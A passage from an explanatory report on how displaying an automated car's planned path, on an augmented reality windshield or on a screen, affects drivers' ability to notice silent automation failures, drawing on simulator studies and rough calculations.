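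Practice may have reduced the differences as well. Wang and colleagues gave every driver a practice drive with one silent failure and then staged six more. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* warns that participants who repeatedly face the same few failures may become highly practiced in responding to them. Wang's team used six different scenarios and varied their order, which makes it harder to learn a particular response. But after two failures involving pedestrians, a driver has reason to watch for the next pedestrian even without a green line. By contrast, Toyota's drivers had seen only successes before the failure.

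Clutter is another possible reason. Toyota's icon had three pointers and two lines, while the fullest Chinese display covered the road scene with colored boxes, labels and a path. Drivers who saw only the boxes rated their situation awareness higher than those who saw both the boxes and the path, so adding the planned path seems to have lowered their ratings. Wang and colleagues suspect that the combination overloaded people. However, clutter can't explain why the path alone showed no benefit, since that display was fairly simple.

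Research on attention partly supports this suspicion. *Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDS* (2025) is about drivers who overlook something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere. It notes that large or prominent graphics can make it harder to notice what is on the road behind them, but it also cites two studies in which boxes around hazards made drivers less likely to overlook things. In a silent failure, the display may put a box around every road user except the pedestrian who matters, and a driver looking from box to box could overlook that pedestrian.

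### After months of use

The Toyota result is the most relevant to someone who has used a system for months, because such an owner would also face a first silent failure after a run of successes, with no practice in handling one. The Chinese drivers had seven failures in one session, including the practice, which no owner would tolerate for long.

But Toyota's drivers had experienced only 20 minutes of faultless automated driving, rather than six months of it. They were also new to the pointers and had just heard from the researchers that the automation had limits. Ono and colleagues leave open whether the benefit would last once drivers are fully used to both the automation and the display.

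People often change their behavior when a car gets new equipment, and not always as its designers intended. Kim (2026) applies this concept, called behavioral adaptation, to driving automation. Streetsblog USA's *Drivers More Reckless When Their Cars Have More 'Safe' AV Tech* (2020) reports a study by MIT and the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in which drivers showed signs of disengagement once they became comfortable with their automated systems. In the survey by VTTI, people who were more positive about the automation's features felt more comfortable doing other things while using it. *Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems*, a review by Cretch, Spray and colleagues (2026) for the UK's Department for Transport, found that inappropriate levels of trust reduced drivers' attention and responsiveness.

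The trust result from China is therefore a warning for long-term use. If showing the planned path raises trust even when the car keeps failing, it may raise trust at least as much in a car that rarely fails, and owners may look at the road less.

The Toyota figures allow a rough estimate of how much a preview can reduce drivers' attention to the road before it does more harm than good. Suppose drivers who are watching the road avoid an undetected object as often as they did in that experiment, 90% of the time with the pointers and 57% with the arrow, and drivers who aren't watching never avoid it. If drivers with the arrow watch the road 80% of the time, they avoid about 45% of such objects. Drivers with the pointers would avoid about the same share if the display made them comfortable enough to watch only 50% of the time.

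## Does it matter whether the preview is on a screen or on the windshield?

The silent-failure experiments at Toyota, at Kennesaw State and by Wang's team all displayed the plan at windshield height, so drivers could see it without looking down. Most cars on sale display it on the instrument cluster or the center screen, where drivers need more steps to compare it with the road.

If an augmented reality windshield display draws a path line on the road and a broken-down van is in the way, the driver can see in one look that the line runs into the van. With an instrument cluster, the driver has to look down at the line, look up again and work out from memory where it would lie on the road. The cluster usually shows the car from behind and above, so the driver also has to translate the drawing into the view from the seat.

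A car traveling at 30 meters per second covers 45 meters while the driver looks down at the screen for 1.5 seconds. If the preview line shows the next three seconds of driving (90 meters), the car has already driven half of it by the time the driver looks up. If the vehicle ahead started braking at 5 meters per second squared just as the driver looked down, it is 5.6 meters closer and 27 km/h slower when the driver looks up.

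Many glances are longer than that. In a BMW driving simulator, Spießl (*Assessment and Support of Error Recognition in Automated Driving*, 2011) measured average glances of 2.0 to 2.5 seconds at the central display while people read text or used a map on it. Checking a path line should take less time than reading, but the driver has to do it repeatedly.

### Errors that a drawn scene can hide

What the driver can see also depends on the kind of mistake the automation makes.

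| The automation's mistake | Path aligned with the road on the windshield | Path in a drawn scene on a screen |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't detect a broken-down van | The line runs into the van | The line runs along an empty lane |
| It places the lane a meter too far left | The line drifts out of the real lane | The line can stay in the middle of the drawn lane |
| It detects a parked car but plans to pass too close | The line clips the car | The line clips the car's icon |
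| It detects a red light but plans to drive on | The line crosses the stop line | The line crosses the stop line, if the screen draws one |

A drawn scene can show the driver that the car has planned badly, but it hides perception errors because the software usually draws the scene from the same data it uses for planning. If the software fails to detect a van, for example, the driver has to notice that the van on the road has no icon on the cluster.

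It isn't clear that drivers make such comparisons. Rittger and colleagues designed their curve display for this purpose. They noted that Tesla's Model S already drew the upcoming curve in front of the driver, and that it was unclear whether or how drivers used it.

A live camera picture with the path drawn over it would solve part of the problem, because it would show the van even if the software had missed it. But the driver would still have to look down at the right moment.

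### A wrong path on a center-console screen

Spießl tested a screen of this kind with wrong planned paths. The preview was a colored strip as wide as the car, covering the next three seconds of driving. Twenty-four people saw the strip on the projected road, as a perfect augmented reality head-up display would show it. Another 24 saw it on a 10.4-inch screen in the center console, drawn over live video of the road, and 23 had no preview.

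They rode along a country road at 60 km/h for 32 minutes with at least one hand resting on the wheel. Seven times, Spießl falsified the lane data so that the car drifted left toward oncoming traffic. The strip showed each drift in advance. All seven errors were in curves. On a straight road, a test driver with his eyes closed had noticed the error at once from the movement of the steering wheel.

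Spießl measured how far the car was from the middle of the lane when the driver steered against it. At 0.98 meters, the car's side reached the lane marking.

| | Path on the road | Path on the center-console screen | No preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| First error | 0.69 m | 1.21 m | 1.29 m |
| Average of the six later errors | 0.55 m | 0.90 m | 0.99 m |

The windshield preview, which showed the path on the road, clearly helped. Over the six later errors, the screen preview did not differ significantly from no preview (p = 0.53). At the first error, which is closest to what an owner would experience, drivers with the screen preview on average let the car cross into the oncoming lane.

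The drift grew roughly with the square of time and reached one meter after about 6.7 seconds. This implies that drivers who saw the path on the road reacted about 1.7 seconds earlier than drivers without a preview, and drivers who had the screen preview reacted about 0.3 seconds earlier.

The screen could still have a modest benefit. The 95% confidence interval for its effect, calculated from the averages and standard deviations, runs from 24 centimeters less drift to 6 centimeters more. Even a 24-centimeter reduction would be only about half the 44-centimeter reduction from the path on the road.

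Drivers with the screen also differed much more from one another (a standard deviation of 0.33 meters, compared with 0.13 without a preview). Perhaps some checked it regularly and reacted early, while others hardly looked at it.

The test favored the screen in one respect, because its video showed the real lane. A scene drawn from the falsified lane data would have shown the car driving down the middle. Spießl had also expected the screen to help people who were busy with the display next to it. Participants were entering a destination on that display during a third of the later errors, but the overall average still showed no clear benefit.

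On the other hand, a cluster is closer to the driver's line of sight than a center console, so drivers might check it more often. Nobody appears to have repeated the test with a drawn scene on an instrument cluster, which is what many drivers have.

### Malfunctions in city traffic

*Augmented Reality Head-Up Display* (Feierle, Schlichtherle and Bengler, 2022) also found that drivers did better with graphics on the windshield. In a simulated city, 52 people supervised a Level 2 car that malfunctioned twice without prompting them to take over, once in its steering and once in its speed control. Drivers with an augmented reality head-up display took over sooner and crashed less often than those with a baseline display. They also spent a smaller share of their time looking at the cluster.

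The experiment is weaker evidence about path lines than it seems. Its abstract describes the graphics only as driving-related information placed where the driver needs it, which could be a planned path or a frame around a pedestrian. It also doesn't state that the baseline showed the same information lower down, so the improvement could have come from the content as well as the position.

Crashes were frequent with both displays, although the abstract gives no counts. The researchers concluded that in cities, partially automated cars need some fallback besides the driver.

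Among drivers who avoided a crash, takeover quality was about the same with either display. That comparison is probably biased against the head-up display. If it prevented some crashes, its average includes those drivers' narrow escapes, while the baseline average leaves out the drivers who crashed.

Drivers with the head-up display also trusted the automation more, although it had failed twice. Wang's participants did too, but the drivers in this study at least took over sooner.

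In an earlier experiment, reported in *Head-Up Displays in Urban Partially Automated Driving* (Feierle, Beller and Bengler, 2019), 30 people used both an augmented reality head-up display, whose graphics line up with the road, and a conventional one, whose graphics do not. With the aligned graphics, people reported higher trust and lower workload and looked at the scene differently, but rated usability about the same. Both displays were at the windshield, so the results suggest that alignment itself makes supervising feel easier, but the experiment didn't test displays that drivers have to look down to see.

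### Lights below the windshield

A strip of lights along the bottom of the windshield is a cheaper compromise. The car can light the part of the strip that points toward its future path, and the driver can notice it while watching the road.

In one simulator experiment, 18 people rode through a German town in a self-driving car, with virtual light bars along the bottom of the projected scene. One design marked possible conflicts with other road users, and another also marked the car's future path. The designs differed little, but only the one with the path was clearly better than no lights.

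In a virtual reality study of critical situations, such as a pedestrian stepping out unexpectedly, 20 people tried four concepts using light bands, a head-up display or augmented reality. All four concepts increased trust. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* also cites a study in which both light strips and augmented reality windshield displays improved the user experience by explaining the car's future trajectory. These results are about how people felt, so they don't show that anyone could recognize a wrong path from the lights.

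That is unlikely for a lane change because the angle is so small. In the example from the section on drawing the path, the car will be 2.39 meters to the left after 90 meters, which is 1.5 degrees from straight ahead. On a strip 80 centimeters from the driver's eyes, the light would move 21 millimeters. But if the driver's head moves 2 centimeters sideways, the light shifts against the road by almost the same angle. A strip can therefore show that a turn is coming at a junction, but the driver can't use it to judge whether the car will stay in its lane.

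### Which findings carry over to a screen?

Toyota's result is the most likely to carry over to a cluster, because drivers in that study already had to connect an icon with the object ahead, as they would with a cluster. So a plan that is always visible on a cluster should still be easier to check than an occasional arrow, provided the driver looks at it.

At the rate estimated from the city eye-tracking study, drivers would look at the cluster for one second about every 14 seconds. Toyota's display should have marked the object 8.2 seconds before the collision, which leaves 5.2 seconds until the time to collision falls to three seconds. The chance that a one-second glance falls at least partly within those 5.2 seconds is about 44% ((5.2 + 1) / 14), so more than half of the drivers would not have looked at the pointers in time.

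The 87% success rate with the Australian photos is less likely to carry over to a drawn scene, because each photo showed the road user and the path together. If the car doesn't detect a pedestrian and the drawn scene leaves them out, a driver who reads the scene correctly would wrongly conclude that no intervention is needed. For the same reason, the Kennesaw State result may not carry over either.

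The effect on trust may carry over to screens more easily than the effect on safety. In the Delft experiments, previews on a center-console tablet raised trust when a sound or voice accompanied them. Showing the path on a screen could therefore relax drivers without helping them take over sooner.

### What can go wrong on the windshield?

The head-up displays in these simulators were better than real ones. *A Review of Automotive AR-HUD Interfaces Across Driver Roles* (Vezzani, Strada and Bottino, 2026) reports that the image in current systems is rarely more than 20 degrees wide. That is wide enough to show the path through a gentle curve but not through a turn at a junction. On a turn with a radius of 15 meters, the path leaves a centered 20-degree image after about 5 meters, and the hood hides much of those 5 meters.

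Alignment is difficult too. The system has to track the driver's eyes, estimate the car's position, model the surroundings and correct for delays. If the image is off by one degree sideways, the end of a 50-meter path appears 0.87 meters from where it should be. Spießl's participants reacted to a drift of 0.55 meters, so a misaligned image could make a sound plan look wrong enough for a driver to intervene. It could also make a wrong path look right.

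Errors in height are worse for braking. From an eye height of 1.2 meters, a stop marker 50 meters ahead is only 1.4 degrees below the horizon. If a bump tilts the car and shifts the image half a degree too low or too high, the marker appears to be about 37 or 79 meters ahead. A small picture on a cluster is less precise, but bumps don't move the marker relative to the drawn scene.

The path can also cover things the driver needs to see. If a car travels at 30 meters per second, 45 meters behind another, half of a three-second path lies beyond the rear of the vehicle in front. The display has to cut the line short or paint it over that vehicle. Spießl avoided the problem by leaving the driver's lane empty, so the good result with the path on the road is weak evidence about dense traffic.

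Even a clear graphic can be misleading. Spießl first tried drawing the future tracks of the wheels, but test drivers confused them with the temporary lane markings at roadworks. The shape of a graphic also matters when it marks a hazard. A box around a pedestrian can hide part of the view, and Vezzani and colleagues describe a study in which people correctly interpreted pedestrians' movements almost three times as often with a virtual shadow on the ground as with a box.

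The review *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024) notes the concern that highlighting all relevant road users could clutter the view and distract the driver. In *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), drivers responded faster to a takeover request on a head-up display than on a head-down one in simple surroundings, but slightly more slowly in complex ones. A busy scene may interfere with a path line even more than with a takeover request, because the driver has to compare the line with the scene behind it.

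Looking at the road does not guarantee that a driver will notice an error, either. In another of Spießl's experiments, road signs showed which lane the car should take, and participants had to correct the car when it took the wrong one. In the version without steering-wheel feedback, participants using an interactive map missed 16 errors, even though they had looked at the road during 15 of them.

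There is also little evidence from real traffic. In the review by Vezzani and colleagues, only 14 of the 99 studies that ran a test included any road testing. The others used simulators, virtual reality, or methods such as images and questionnaires, where researchers can draw graphics across the whole windshield without alignment error.

### Where a screen is the better place

An augmented reality image has to match the driver's eye position, so it is of little use to passengers. Everyone in the front, and often in the back, can see a center screen. Passengers don't have to catch errors, so a missing icon matters less to them than knowing that the car is about to turn. However, looking down at the screen may make them feel sick.

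A screen can also show more of a long plan. Through the windshield, the road from 100 to 192 meters ahead spans only about a third of a degree vertically, and a bend or a truck may hide it. A center screen can switch to a view from directly above, which gives each meter of road the same space. NVIDIA's planner covers 192 meters at 30 meters per second. If that distance filled a picture 15 centimeters high, each meter would take up 0.78 millimeters.

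Braking is much easier to see in the view from above. When the car brakes at 5 meters per second squared, the dot showing where it will be in three seconds moves by almost 18 millimeters, compared with 1.2 millimeters in the perspective drawing discussed earlier. However, the lane is less than 3 millimeters wide in this view, so it would be a poor way to check how much room a lane change leaves.
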